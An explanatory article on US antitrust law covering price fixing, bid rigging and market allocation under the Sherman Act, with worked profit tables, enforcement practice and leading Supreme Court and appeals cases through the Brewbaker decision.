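# Price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation in the United States: what counts as a cartel, how cartels are found and prosecuted, and what changes when software sets the price

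## What a cartel is, and the law that forbids it

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit competition among themselves. They may agree on prices (price fixing), decide in advance which of them will win a contract or auction (bid rigging), or divide up customers, territories, products or workers (market allocation). In the United States all three are crimes under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890 against the trusts, combinations of companies that dominated several major industries. Prosecutors still use it regularly. In August 2026 a federal jury in Oklahoma City convicted an erosion-control company, its vice-president and an estimator of fixing prices and rigging bids in a scheme aimed at more than $100 million of publicly funded road contracts, according to *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), an enforcement review by the law firm Morrison Foerster.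 The Justice Department now also applies Section 1 to competitors who let a shared computer program guide their prices.

### Why competitors agree, and why they cheat

Suppose two firms sell identical gravel in one county, and each chooses a high or low price every month. The table gives invented monthly profits, in thousands of dollars, for each combination of prices.

| | Firm B prices high | Firm B prices low |
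|---|---|---|
| **Firm A prices high** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 20, B earns 180 |
| **Firm A prices low** | A earns 180, B earns 20 | A earns 60, B earns 60 |

If firm B prices high, firm A earns 100 by doing the same and 180 by undercutting, because most of the county's buyers switch to A. If B prices low, A earns 20 by pricing high and 60 by pricing low. The low price is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B. Two firms that decide separately therefore earn 60 each, although each would earn 100 if both priced high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in this case it benefits the buyers.

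An agreement to price high would raise the pair's combined total from 120 a month to 200, and their customers would pay for the increase. Some customers would also buy less gravel, or none. The table omits what they lose by going without, since no seller collects it.

Agreeing on the high price does not change either firm's payoffs. If A can count on B to price high, A does best by cutting its own price and taking 180 for the month. B knows this and has the same incentive. Neither firm can sue if the other breaks the agreement, because a court will not enforce an illegal contract. A cartel therefore needs its own way to enforce the agreement.

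An understanding comes first: the members have to know what they have promised, whether that is a price, a list of customers or a turn to win. Then they need some way to watch one another, since a firm that undercuts in secret collects an extra 80 for every month in which nobody notices. And they need a way to punish. In the gravel example the obvious punishment is for B to drop its own price, which B has reason to do anyway, as that takes it from 20 back up to 60. A then also earns 60, which is 40 a month less than the cartel would have paid. Two months of low prices cancel the gain from one month of cheating, and a third leaves A worse off than if it had kept its word. If B takes three months to notice, the low prices have to last more than six. (The threat works only because the firms meet again month after month.)

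Real cartels do make such arrangements. According to the Justice Department's primer *Price Fixing, Bid Rigging, and Market Allocation Schemes*, participants in a price-fixing conspiracy often set up a policing mechanism to hold everyone to the agreement. The primer's list of conditions that favour collusion also fits the table fairly well. When there are few sellers, fewer parties have to agree. If the product is standardised, they can settle on one price instead of bargaining over differences in design, features and service.

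*Federal Antitrust Crime* (2023), a Justice Department primer for investigators, describes a paving company president who tried to divide highway crack-sealing work with his largest competitor. He proposed that his company stop competing in Nebraska and South Dakota and that the competitor stop bidding in Montana and Wyoming. In calls that federal agents recorded, he explained that the two companies were each other's only real competition and that dividing the work would raise both companies' margins. He pleaded guilty to attempted monopolisation under Section 2, the Act's separate ban on monopolising, which prosecutors can use when an invitation to collude never becomes an agreement.

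A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and the crime is complete once the firms agree. If two gravel firms agree to charge a high price and one undercuts the other the next morning, both are still guilty. Prosecutors do not have to prove that prices rose or that any customer lost money. But two firms that independently decide to charge high prices do not violate Section 1, even if their customers cannot tell the difference.

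### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, as reproduced in the National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)*, declares illegal "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that is "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States, or with foreign nations". It mentions the States because Congress was relying on its constitutional power over interstate commerce. Several States already had similar laws for trade within their own borders. The rest of the section makes a violation a crime, originally a misdemeanour and since 1974 a felony.

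Read literally, the word "every" would forbid nearly all contracts, because nearly any contract restrains somebody. A bakery that promises all its bread to one café can't then sell to the café next door. A guide by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, gives the example of two people who form a partnership and so stop competing with each other.

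The Supreme Court dealt with the problem in 1911 in *Standard Oil Co. v. United States*, when the government was trying to break up John D. Rockefeller's oil combination. Government lawyers argued that the statute left no room for judgment and that a court had only to apply the ban to whatever its words literally covered. The government won the case, but Chief Justice Edward White rejected this argument. He replied that Congress had banned restraints of trade without defining them, so a judge needed some standard to decide whether a given contract was one. Without a standard, he reasoned, either the Act outlawed every contract that touched interstate commerce, which would destroy the right to make contracts, or nobody could tell what the Act covered and no court could enforce it. White took the standard from the older common law, which was the source of Congress's phrase "restraint of trade"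 and by then condemned only undue or unreasonable restraints.

*Standard Oil Co. v. United States*, a reference entry on the case by Lewis (2022), recounts that Justice John Marshall Harlan supported the break-up but criticised the rule of reason for straying from the statute's clear language. Harlan had a point about the text, which does not contain the word "unreasonable". In two railway cases of the 1890s, the Court had also used language that seemed to rule out any appeal to reasonableness, and White had to declare that language "limited and qualified". But courts still reject the literal reading because it would in theory ban all contracts, according to *Sherman Act Section 1 Fundamentals* by Armstrong, Carroll and Yook.

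For cartels, White's treatment of the railway cases matters at least as much as his general standard. He wrote that the nature and character of the railways' agreements created "a conclusive presumption" that brought them within the statute, and that a judge could not exempt them by asking whether they had been a good idea. So the opinion that gave Section 1 its flexible standard also left room for a class of agreements that are illegal whatever their justification.

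Courts now apply two main tests. Under the per se rule, certain agreements are illegal whatever their effect or justification. Once a prosecutor or plaintiff proves a plain agreement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide a market, the defendants cannot argue that the prices were fair or that the industry needed the agreement to survive. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits in a defined market. According to the FTC, this inquiry focuses on the nature of the agreement, the harm that could follow and whether the agreement is reasonably necessary to achieve the benefits.

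If the two gravel firms agree on the high price and do nothing else together, they fall under the per se rule. If they open a quarry that neither could afford alone, and agree on how to run it, a court would normally consider whether the venture benefits buyers before ruling it illegal. Lawyers call the first kind of agreement "naked", and naked agreements are the ones the Justice Department prosecutes as crimes, according to A&O Shearman's *Cartels Comparative Guide* (2024).

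The law also distinguishes agreements by who makes them. A horizontal agreement is between competitors, such as two manufacturers or two retailers. A vertical agreement is between firms at different levels of the supply chain, such as a manufacturer and the retailer that sells its goods, and courts generally judge it under the rule of reason. The table of profits helps to explain the difference in treatment. Two gravel firms compete for the same customers, so each can gain from the other's promise not to compete, while a gravel firm and the builder who buys from it have opposing interests in the price. The two categories can overlap when vertical dealings have horizontal effects. Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, gives the example of a retailer that gets several competing manufacturers to stop supplying a rival shop.

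Hardly any of this vocabulary comes from the statute. The 1890 Act defined only one word, "person", which it extended to corporations and associations. It did not define "cartel" or "price fixing", and Congress has not since added either definition to Section 1. Voteview's *The Sherman Anti-Trust Act of 1890* quotes Justice Harlan Stone, who later called the vagueness "perhaps not uncalculated" and said it left the courts to give the statute its content.

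The working definitions therefore come from court decisions and from enforcers' choices about what to charge. A Supreme Court ruling binds every lower court, but a judge may disagree with the Justice Department's primers, which contain the most convenient definitions of the three crimes. Each primer has a footnote saying that it has no force of law. Enforcement practice can also change while the wording of the prohibition stays the same, as it did for naked agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers. The Department announced in October 2016 that it would prosecute these agreements, as A&O Shearman note, and by 2023 its primer for investigators listed them as a form of market allocation.

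### Who enforces the law, and what they must prove

Only the Justice Department can bring a criminal antitrust case. Its Antitrust Division, which had more than 100 criminal prosecutors in 2023, handles these cases and charges both companies and individuals. The Division can also bring a civil suit asking a judge to order the defendants to stop, a power that dates from the original Act.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division brought a civil case, which cannot lead to prison sentences, against three egg producers. Many wholesale egg contracts base their price on a daily quotation from Urner Barry, a market reporting company that considers spot market bids when it sets the quotation. The Division alleged that Cal-Maine, Hickman's and Versova had agreed to place large numbers of bids, some of them timed for the hours before publication, to raise the quotation. With the suit,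 the Justice Department (2026) filed proposed settlements that would bar the companies from coordinating in this way again, if the court approves them.

The Federal Trade Commission has only civil powers and does not technically enforce the Sherman Act. It enforces its own statute of 1914, which bans "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court has said that every violation of the Sherman Act also violates the 1914 statute, so the Commission can pursue the same conduct under its own statute. It often settles through a consent order, in which a company agrees to stop a practice and need not admit that it broke the law. If the case does not settle, the Commission can try it before an administrative law judge, with appeals to the commissioners and then to the federal courts. The Commission and the Justice Department consult before either opens an investigation, and the Commission may refer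 evidence of a crime to the Justice Department, according to the FTC's guide to the enforcers.

State attorneys general can sue under federal law, either for their residents or for the State itself when it was one of the buyers. They can also sue under their State's own antitrust statute. A suit on behalf of residents is called a *parens patriae* ("parent of the country") suit. Congress authorised such suits for damages in 1976, but only for injuries to natural persons, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Powers and Duties 4th Edition Chapter 15.0 Antitrust Courtesy Chapter* (2021), so a company that overpaid has to bring its own claim.

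Seventeen attorneys general joined the egg suit, but States do not always follow the federal government. The Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) describes States that increasingly file their own actions, press for tougher remedies and continue cases after the federal government has settled. A cartel member that settles with the Division may still face considerable litigation.

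Much of that litigation will be private. Businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, usually to recover the money they lost because of a violation. A successful plaintiff can collect three times the loss, and plaintiffs can also ask for a court order against the conduct. They cannot sue under the Commission's 1914 statute, so they rely on the Sherman Act, the Clayton Act of 1914, or state law.

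The burden of proof depends on whether the case is criminal or civil. In a criminal trial, the Division must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the conspiracy existed at about the time alleged, that the defendant knowingly joined it, and that it had a connection to interstate or foreign commerce. In a civil case, the plaintiff, whether a government or a private buyer, must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. A juror who thought it 70 per cent likely that the gravel firms had agreed should find an agreement in the civil case and vote to acquit in the criminal one. Private plaintiffs may also offer a successful federal prosecution as *prima facie* evidence, which is enough to establish the point unless the defendant rebuts it.

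The standard is even lower at the start of a civil suit, because the plaintiff only has to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Daniel Glad, the Division's acting head of criminal enforcement, stressed this difference in September 2026 when he discussed a suit against Atlantic City hotels over their pricing software. An appeals court had revived the suit in July. According to Morrison Foerster, Glad said that it was a private case at the pleading stage, and that in a criminal case the government would have to prove the agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

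## Price fixing, and why no excuse is heard

Price fixing is an agreement among competitors that raises, lowers, holds or otherwise sets a price or part of a price. The parties must be competitors for the sale in question, so two rival gravel firms are not fixing prices when one buys a truckload from the other and they agree on the price.

### More than one number

The two gravel firms can fix prices without ever discussing what a tonne costs. They do so if they agree to drop their discount for large orders, add the same fuel surcharge, calculate quotes with the same formula or keep crushed stone a set amount more expensive than sand. The Justice Department lists all of these in its 2023 primer, along with agreements to notify others before cutting a price. Its older primer adds agreements not to advertise prices.

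The resulting prices do not have to match either. If one firm charges $10 a tonne and the other $9, and they agree on a 5 per cent increase, they have fixed both new prices, $10.50 and $9.45. An archived manual for prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Identifying Sherman Act Violations*, describes a similar case, in which a traditionally cheaper company adopts the same increase as everyone else. The manual also warns that identical prices do not prove a conspiracy by themselves, because competition can produce them too.

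Buyers can fix prices as well. If the gravel firms lease their pits from local farmers and agree on the most they will pay, the farmers lose the benefit of competition for their land. The agreement is illegal even if cheaper leases might lead to cheaper gravel.

The largest example of fixing one component of a price comes from air transport. The Antitrust Division and the Federal Bureau of Investigation uncovered conspiracies to fix passenger fares and air cargo rates on certain routes to and from the United States. Part of the cargo scheme fixed surcharges, one for fuel and another for security after the September 11 attacks. Prosecutors charged 22 airlines and 21 executives, and the government recovered more than $1.8 billion in criminal fines, according to the Justice Department. An agreement on a surcharge removes competition over part of the total a shipper pays, even if the airlines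 can, in principle, still undercut each other on the basic freight rate.

### Four cases, and the excuses they closed off

The Supreme Court had condemned price agreements since the railway cases of the 1890s, but defendants kept offering to prove that their prices were fair. In *United States v. Trenton Potteries Company* (1927) the Court explained why a jury need not consider fairness. Twenty-three companies that together made 82 per cent of the country's bathroom pottery had fixed prices through their trade association. The trial judge told the jurors that if they found such an agreement, they could convict without considering whether the prices were reasonable. An appeals court threw out the convictions, and the Supreme Court restored them by five votes to three.

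Justice Stone reasoned that a group with the power to set a reasonable price also has the power to set an unreasonable one. Even if the members never abuse that power, costs and demand change, and without competition a price that was fair when they agreed on it may stay the same long after it has become unfair. If the law allowed reasonable fixed prices, the government would have to keep checking them. Stone also doubted that judges had any usable standard of fairness. To find one, he wrote, they would need to survey the whole economy and choose between "rival philosophies".

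The potters dominated their industry, so their case did not settle how to treat a group with less power, or one that influenced prices without setting them. *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940) raised both questions. In the mid-1930s some independent refiners had surplus gasoline that they could neither store nor sell to regular customers. They sold this "distress" gasoline on the spot market, in single tank-car loads for prompt delivery. The major oil companies sold to wholesalers in the Midwest at prices tied to the spot price, so a few distress sales could lower the price of a much larger volume. The majors therefore organised a buying programme. They regularly estimated the surplus, assigned each seller to one of the majors, and bought the surplus at the going market price.

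Nobody in the programme had agreed on a price list. The companies argued that they had merely removed an abuse, that competition still set the spot price, and that gasoline prices had risen for other reasons, such as limits on crude production and a recovering economy. Justice William Douglas answered that the programme had contributed to the rise and that this was enough. He wrote that prices are fixed "because they are agreed upon," whether firms agree on a range, a level or a formula linked to the market, and even if they agree to pay the fair market price.

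The companies pointed out that they had bought least in the spring of 1935, when prices were rising, and most in the summer and early autumn of 1936, when prices were falling. If their purchases drove the price, one might expect the reverse. Douglas replied that anyone maintaining a price floor would buy in this pattern, because the floor needs support only when prices fall towards it.

Douglas also rejected the defense that the industry faced ruinous competition. He observed that price fixers had nearly always said this, and that if courts began weighing the claim, every trial would become an argument about reasonable prices. Only Congress could make an exception for a troubled industry, and it had done so in a 1933 recovery statute that let companies obtain immunity for such schemes with the President's approval. The oil companies never obtained that immunity. They said federal officials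 had known of the buying and tacitly approved it, but Douglas held that this was no substitute. The companies had also carried on well after the statute expired in June 1935.

In a much-cited footnote, Douglas wrote that a conspiracy to fix prices violates Section 1 even if its members lacked the means to control the market and did nothing to carry out the plan. The Court did not strictly need to decide this, because the prosecutors had to prove that prices in the region had risen in order to bring the case in Wisconsin, and they had done so. But the footnote fits the rule that the crime is complete once the firms agree.

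By 1980 the remaining arguments were about which terms of sale count as part of the price. *Catalano, Inc. v. Target Sales, Inc.* (1980) was a civil suit by beer retailers around Fresno, California. They alleged that their wholesalers had competed by offering free credit, for up to the 30 or 42 days that state law allowed, until they secretly agreed in 1967 to demand payment on or before delivery. A shopkeeper who borrows at 12 per cent a year saves nearly $100 by paying for a $10,000 delivery 30 days after it arrives. The agreement would have ended that saving even if the list price of beer stayed the same. The Court, assuming the allegations were true, held that ending free credit amounted to ending a discount.

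A lower court had seen two possible benefits. New wholesalers might find it easier to enter the market if they didn't have to give credit, and prices would be easier to compare once everybody sold for cash. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Any cartel that raises prices makes its market more attractive to newcomers, so by the first argument the most successful cartels would be the safest from prosecution. Easier comparison is no excuse either, because every industry-wide price agreement makes it easier to know what the sellers charge. The Court conceded that competition might eventually force the wholesalers to cut their invoice prices by as much as the lost credit was worth, but thought this too uncertain to rely on. The same reasoning applies to the airline that says it could have competed on the basic freight rate.

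Two years later, in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Court faced much more sympathetic defendants. About 1,750 doctors, some 70 per cent of those practising in the county around Phoenix, belonged to a non-profit foundation that set *maximum* fees. The foundation gave each service a numerical weight and multiplied it by a dollar figure for the specialty. For general medicine the figure was $8 in 1972 and $10 in 1974, so the ceiling for a service with a weight of 5 rose from $40 to $50. Members voted on the fee schedule. Insurers whose plans the foundation approved agreed to pay up to the ceiling, and the doctors agreed to accept that as full payment. The doctors could charge less, and could charge uninsured patients more.

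Arizona said that the regular increases in the schedule raised fees. The foundation said that the ceilings had saved patients and insurers millions of dollars. The case had not gone to trial, so the Court had to accept the foundation's version, but it still held the agreement illegal per se by four votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a common ceiling tends to give all doctors the same payment, whatever their skill or willingness to try difficult procedures, and may discourage newcomers. He added that a maximum can disguise a uniform price. There was some reason to suspect this, since 85 to 95 per cent of the county's doctors billed at or above the ceiling. If insurers wanted a cap on fees, they could set one themselves without the doctors voting on it. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought the plan too new and the record too thin for the Court to condemn it without a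 trial.

In 1997 the Court stopped applying the per se rule to maximum prices that a supplier imposes on its dealers, overruling one of the decisions on which Stevens had relied. That change concerned vertical agreements, so *Maricopa* still governs competitors who agree on maximum prices.

### Why judges refuse to look

The main argument for the per se rule is that an agreement between competitors that only sets a price nearly always hurts their customers or suppliers and seldom offers any benefit in return. According to Stevens, once experience lets judges confidently predict that the rule of reason will condemn a type of agreement, they stop holding the full inquiry each time.

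Examining each agreement would also require a long trial, and judges would get some cases wrong. The rule of reason calls for evidence about the history and structure of a whole industry, and judges often lack the expertise to tell what a practice did to competition. Suppose that 97 of 100 price-fixing agreements are harmful and three are harmless, and that judges who examine each one are wrong a tenth of the time. They will make about ten mistakes, nearly all of them by allowing harmful agreements. If they condemn all 100 without examining them, they will make three mistakes and avoid 100 trials. In general, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the blanket rule produces fewer mistakes whenever the share of harmless agreements is smaller than the judges' error rate.

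The rule also gives clear warning. A sales manager can understand "do not agree on prices with a competitor" without an economist's help. Clear warning matters more when the penalty is prison, because a defendant convicted under a looser standard could fairly complain that nobody could have known in advance what was illegal.

The objection is that the rule penalizes the people who made the three harmless agreements. In *Maricopa* Stevens acknowledged that, for the sake of certainty and efficiency, the Court had tolerated striking down some agreements that a full inquiry might have shown to be reasonable. Whether that trade is fair depends on how often agreements are harmless. If 30 in 100 were, the judges in the example would do far better to examine each one. The rule also makes that frequency hard to check, since courts that exclude evidence of benefits never find out how often the benefits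 were real. Economists can still study cartels outside court. Stevens cited one of them, F. M. Scherer, who wrote in 1970 that most American economists concerned with antitrust policy shared his view that examining each agreement would cost more than it was worth.

I think the objection has little force when competitors simply agree to charge more, and even the dissenters in *Maricopa* were not defending such an agreement. It has force when competitors are doing something else together and the price term is part of it.

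### When the price term serves a larger project

Courts answered this objection before the phrase "per se" came into use. In 1898 William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge and later President and Chief Justice, decided *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* Six makers of cast-iron pipe had divided up cities and held private auctions to choose which of them would win other contracts. They argued that their prices were reasonable and that they had only wanted to avoid ruinous competition.

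Taft began with restraints that the common law had long allowed. When a baker sells her shop, she may promise the buyer not to open another one across the street. The promise limits competition, but without it the customers the buyer is paying for might follow the baker to her new shop, and the sale might never happen. Taft called a restraint ancillary if it was subordinate to a lawful main contract and went no further than that contract needed. A promise not to bake in the same town for three years might pass this test, but a promise never to bake again anywhere in the country probably would not.

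The pipe makers had no main contract. Their agreement only restricted competition, so a judge had nothing against which to measure the need for the restriction. Taft wrote that courts that tried to decide how much restraint of this kind was good for the public had "set sail on a sea of doubt". The Supreme Court largely upheld his decision in 1899. In *Trenton Potteries*, Stone quoted Taft's refusal to consider whether prices were reasonable.

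The Justice Department still applies Taft's distinction, including to agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers. It prosecutes these agreements when they are not reasonably necessary to a separate, legitimate collaboration, such as a joint venture. The collaboration has to be real. The paving company president who tried to divide highway work with his rival also proposed a sham transaction to disguise the arrangement.

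*Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1979) extended the idea to a joint project that could not exist without a common price. A broadcaster needs the copyright holder's permission for each song it plays. The organisations ASCAP and BMI, which represented tens of thousands of composers and publishers, each sold broadcasters a blanket licence to use everything in its catalogue as often as they liked for one fee. The television network CBS sued, arguing that composers who should have competed with one another were letting a common agent set a single price.

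The Supreme Court agreed that the two organisations were literally fixing prices, but it declined to apply the per se rule for that reason alone. It asked whether the practice was one that would "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". A broadcaster could hardly negotiate with thousands of composers before each programme, and a composer working alone could hardly monitor every station in the country. The blanket licence solved both problems. It also gave buyers immediate access to the whole catalogue, which no individual composer could sell and which someone had to price. Composers remained free to license their own songs separately. The Court sent the case back for analysis under the rule of reason, and in 1980 the appeals court ruled for the two organisations.

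*BMI* and *Maricopa* sit awkwardly together. The Arizona doctors also said that their agreement made a new product possible, an insurance plan that guaranteed full cover with a wide choice of doctors. Stevens replied that insurers sold the insurance while the doctors went on selling their own services as independent, competing businesses. They had no financial interest in the foundation. One way to reconcile the decisions is to look at what each group of defendants had to show. It does not help to prove that fixing a price did some good. The defendants have to show that they were running a joint business, or selling a joint product, that needed the price. Even then they have only earned a hearing under the rule of reason, which they may lose. (Courts face the same choice between the two tests when competitors share pricing software.)

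### Three agreements to try it on

The per se rule applies when competitors who would otherwise have set their prices separately agree on price and share no genuine project that reasonably needs the agreement.

Suppose two rival plumbers agree to charge $90 for a call-out, which barely covers the drive, and keep setting their own hourly rates. This is still price fixing, because the call-out fee is part of what a customer pays, as the surcharge was for air cargo. The plumbers have no joint business that needs a common fee. Proof that $90 is reasonable, or that other plumbers in town charge less, would not help them.

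Suppose two gravel firms build a quarry together and set one price for its gravel. Both put in capital, both lose money if the quarry fails, and the quarry company sells the gravel, so it has to set a price. In *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule to a lawful joint venture of two oil companies that set a single price for the gasoline it sold under both their brands. But if the gravel firms also agree on prices for the pits that each still owns and runs separately, making that agreement at the quarry's board meetings does not protect it, because the quarry does not need it.

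**A trade association sends its members a list of "suggested" fees.** The hard part is telling whether the members have agreed to follow it. If they have, they are fixing prices even though the fees are called "suggested", and the Justice Department counts agreements to adhere to a minimum fee schedule as price fixing. If each member reads the list and then decides alone, they have not agreed on a price, although an investigator will want to know why the association sent it. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a couple buying a house in Virginia wrote to 36 other lawyers after the first one quoted the fee in the county bar association's schedule. Nineteen replied, and none would charge less. The state bar had warned that lawyers who habitually undercut such schedules could face discipline. The Supreme Court held that this was price fixing, and said that a purely advisory schedule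 would have raised a different question.

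## Bid rigging

Bid rigging occurs when some or all of the bidders for a contract agree in advance who will win it, instead of competing for it as the buyer intends. The buyer may be a state awarding a highway contract under formal rules or a factory owner who phones three roofers for quotes, since the Justice Department also counts informal bidding for private buyers.

Bid rigging is a form of price fixing, and courts apply the per se rule to it. State courts routinely refused to enforce such agreements well before Congress passed the Sherman Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 request for Supreme Court review (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

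### How bidders decide who wins

In bid suppression, a firm lets a rival win by not bidding or by withdrawing its bid. This takes little effort, but a buyer who expected four bids and receives one may become suspicious or advertise the job again.

Complementary bids, or cover bids, avoid that problem. The agreed losers submit bids that are too high or contain terms the buyer can't accept, and the buyer believes that the lowest of several bids must be competitive. The Justice Department calls this the most frequent form of bid rigging. Somebody usually has to tell the losers what figure to stay above. *Recognizing Antitrust Conspiracies and Working with the Antitrust Division*, a set of Justice Department training slides, gives an invented example in which a contractor who wants $850,000 to demolish a bridge asks a rival to bid higher. The rival offers to bid $900,000 if it can have the next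 job.

With that condition, the two firms have started a rotation, in which bidders take turns winning. They may divide contracts by size or customer so that each wins work of about the same value over time.

The winner can also pay the losers, in cash or by giving them subcontracts. Sometimes the lowest bidder withdraws in return for a subcontract from the next lowest. Suppose the two lowest bids for a culvert are $400,000 and $460,000. If the lower bidder withdraws, the buyer pays $60,000 more, and the new winner can share half of that with the lower bidder by overpaying it to do some of the digging.

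The buyer's own staff may take part in bid rigging. In Guam, the director of parks and recreation organised it among contractors repairing typhoon damage. He also took more than $100,000 in bribes, and a court sentenced him to over eight years in prison for the bid rigging and related crimes.

### Three pavers and one road

Suppose a town wants to resurface a road. Paver A can do the work for $1.00 million, B for $1.05 million and C for $1.10 million. These costs include an ordinary profit, so each firm would accept a price equal to its cost if it had to. The town will reject any bid above $1.25 million and advertise the job again.

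| | Cost | Lowest bid it would make in competition | Rigged bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paver A** | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $1.24 million |
| **Paver B** | $1.05 million | $1.05 million | $1.27 million |
| **Paver C** | $1.10 million | $1.10 million | $1.30 million |

If the three compete, A wins at roughly $1.05 million. It has no reason to go much lower, and if it asks for much more, B can profitably underbid it. (With sealed bids A has to guess B's cost, so the price could land somewhat above or below that figure.)

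If A, B and C agree that A will win, A only has to stay below the price at which the town would reject all the bids and ask for new ones. A bids $1.24 million, and B and C submit higher bids as cover. The town pays $190,000 more than it would have under competition, an overcharge of about 18 per cent.

A's extra profit rises from $50,000 to $240,000. If it pays B and C $60,000 each, it keeps $120,000, which is $70,000 more than it would have earned by competing. B and C would not have won the contract, so each gains the full $60,000. The three firms' combined gain of $190,000 equals the town's loss.

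B could cheat by bidding $1.23 million, which would win it the job and earn it $180,000, three times its promised share. But public buyers often announce the bids, so A would find out quickly and could refuse to cooperate on the next road. The Justice Department lists repeated purchases among the conditions that favour collusion.

The pavers could avoid paying one another by taking turns winning. Over three identical contracts at $1.24 million each, A would earn $240,000, B $190,000 and C $140,000. The town would overpay by $570,000, but the firms would gain only $420,000 compared with competing for all three. The $150,000 difference is the extra cost of having B and C do work that A could have done for less. In exchange, the firms leave no trail of payments for an investigator to follow.

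A fourth paver that refused to join would limit the overcharge. If its cost were $1.08 million, A would have to bid slightly less than that to win, and the overcharge would fall to about $30,000.

### Buyers who rig an auction

Buyers at an auction compete with one another, and they gain when the price stays low. When a homeowner stops paying a mortgage, the lender can put the house up for public auction. The proceeds repay the debt, and the former owner may receive some of what is left.

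Starting in 2010, the Antitrust Division and the FBI investigated groups of property speculators who agreed not to compete at foreclosure auctions. Some paid others not to bid, and some let one member buy the house cheaply and then held a "knockoff" auction among themselves to decide who would keep it. By October 2023 the government had prosecuted more than 130 individuals and several companies over auctions in California, Georgia, Alabama and North Carolina, according to the Justice Department.

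Suppose four speculators would push the price of a house to $290,000 if they competed. Instead, three stay silent and the fourth buys it for $230,000. The bidding at their knockoff auction reaches $290,000, and the winner pays the $60,000 difference to the other three, $20,000 each. The winner spends the same total as in an honest auction. If the former owner owed $220,000, she receives $10,000 before fees instead of $70,000. If she owed more than $290,000, her lender loses the $60,000.

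The knockoff auction also shows which member will pay the most for the house, which the group might otherwise argue about. The private auctions in *Addyston Pipe* served a similar purpose, and the winner paid the other pipe makers a "bonus".

### Bidders who also supply each other

The pavers and speculators did no business with each other outside the scheme. In *United States v. Brewbaker* (2023), the two bidders were also a manufacturer and its dealer, and a federal appeals court refused to apply the per se rule.

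North Carolina's Department of Transportation regularly sought bids for aluminium structures that prevent flooding near roads. Only Contech, Pomona and Lane consistently bid. Contech made aluminium pipe and plate, and Pomona had been its dealer in the state since 1988. When Pomona won, it bought the metal from Contech, and the metal accounted for about three-quarters of Pomona's bid. When Contech won, it supplied the metal and Pomona provided the services. Each therefore had a legitimate reason to ask the other for a price before bidding.

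In 2009 a sales manager named Brent Brewbaker took charge of Contech's bids. From then on, he or a colleague would get Pomona's total bid and add a small percentage to it, so that Contech always lost to Pomona. Lane nearly always bid higher than both, so Pomona generally won. Brewbaker varied the percentage to avoid suspicion and deleted messages. Contech and Pomona both certified that they had bid "competitively and without collusion". Between 2009 and 2018 Pomona won about 340 contracts worth more than $23.9 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

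Contech gained by selling the metal. Its losing bids kept it on the State's list for emergency work and served as a backup in case Pomona's bid failed on a technicality. Brewbaker also believed that the State would not award a contract with fewer than three bids.

Contech pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Brewbaker of bid rigging and of mail and wire fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and a $111,000 fine, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In December 2023 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the bid-rigging conviction and upheld the fraud convictions. Its opinion appears in an appendix to the Solicitor General's *Application for an Extension of Time* (2024).

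Judge Julius Richardson reasoned that a court should classify an agreement by the relationship between the parties. Contech and Pomona were competitors, which made their agreement horizontal, but they were also supplier and dealer, which made it vertical, so he called it a "hybrid restraint". As he read its decisions, the Supreme Court had applied the per se rule only to firms "only related as competitors". Judges had to presume that the rule of reason applied to any new category of agreement, unless economic evidence showed that such agreements almost always harmed competition.

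Richardson thought this agreement might not reduce competition overall, and he used Nike as an example. Nike sells through shops such as Foot Locker and also directly to customers online. If Nike undercuts Foot Locker, the shop may put less effort into selling Nike shoes, or stop stocking them, and Nike becomes a weaker competitor to Adidas. A promise not to undercut the shop ends some competition between two sellers of Nikes but may increase competition between Nike and other brands. In the same way, Contech might keep Pomona's loyalty by never underbidding it, and so compete more effectively with other aluminium makers. Richardson held only that this was possible, not that it had happened, but the possibility was enough to rule out the per se rule. The indictment had alleged only a per se violation, so the charge failed.

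The Justice Department had argued that the court should look at what the agreement restricted. Contech and Pomona were rival bidders while the State was choosing a contractor, and they had agreed on their bids. Contech's sale of aluminium to Pomona came afterwards.

Richardson replied with a hypothetical in which Contech told Pomona what to bid and then set its own bid slightly higher. Since 2007, courts have applied the rule of reason when a manufacturer controls its dealer's price, but two bidders who coordinate their bids are normally committing a crime. He thought the government had no principled way to tell whether this arrangement was a manufacturer controlling its dealer's price or two bidders coordinating. The difficulty is real, but the Department's test suggests an answer. The instruction to Pomona could be an ordinary vertical restraint, while a promise about Contech's own bid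 would limit competition between the two as bidders.

In its petition to the Supreme Court, the Department cited older cases in which rivals also did business with each other. Some of the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* bought gasoline from others in the scheme. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), one company licensed another's bar exam course materials, and the two divided the country between them. The Supreme Court held the division "unlawful on its face". The closest match was *United States v. Koppers* (1981), in which two companies rigged bids for road resurfacing while one bought road tar from the other. The federal appeals court in New York applied the per se rule because the two were "indisputably horizontal competitors".

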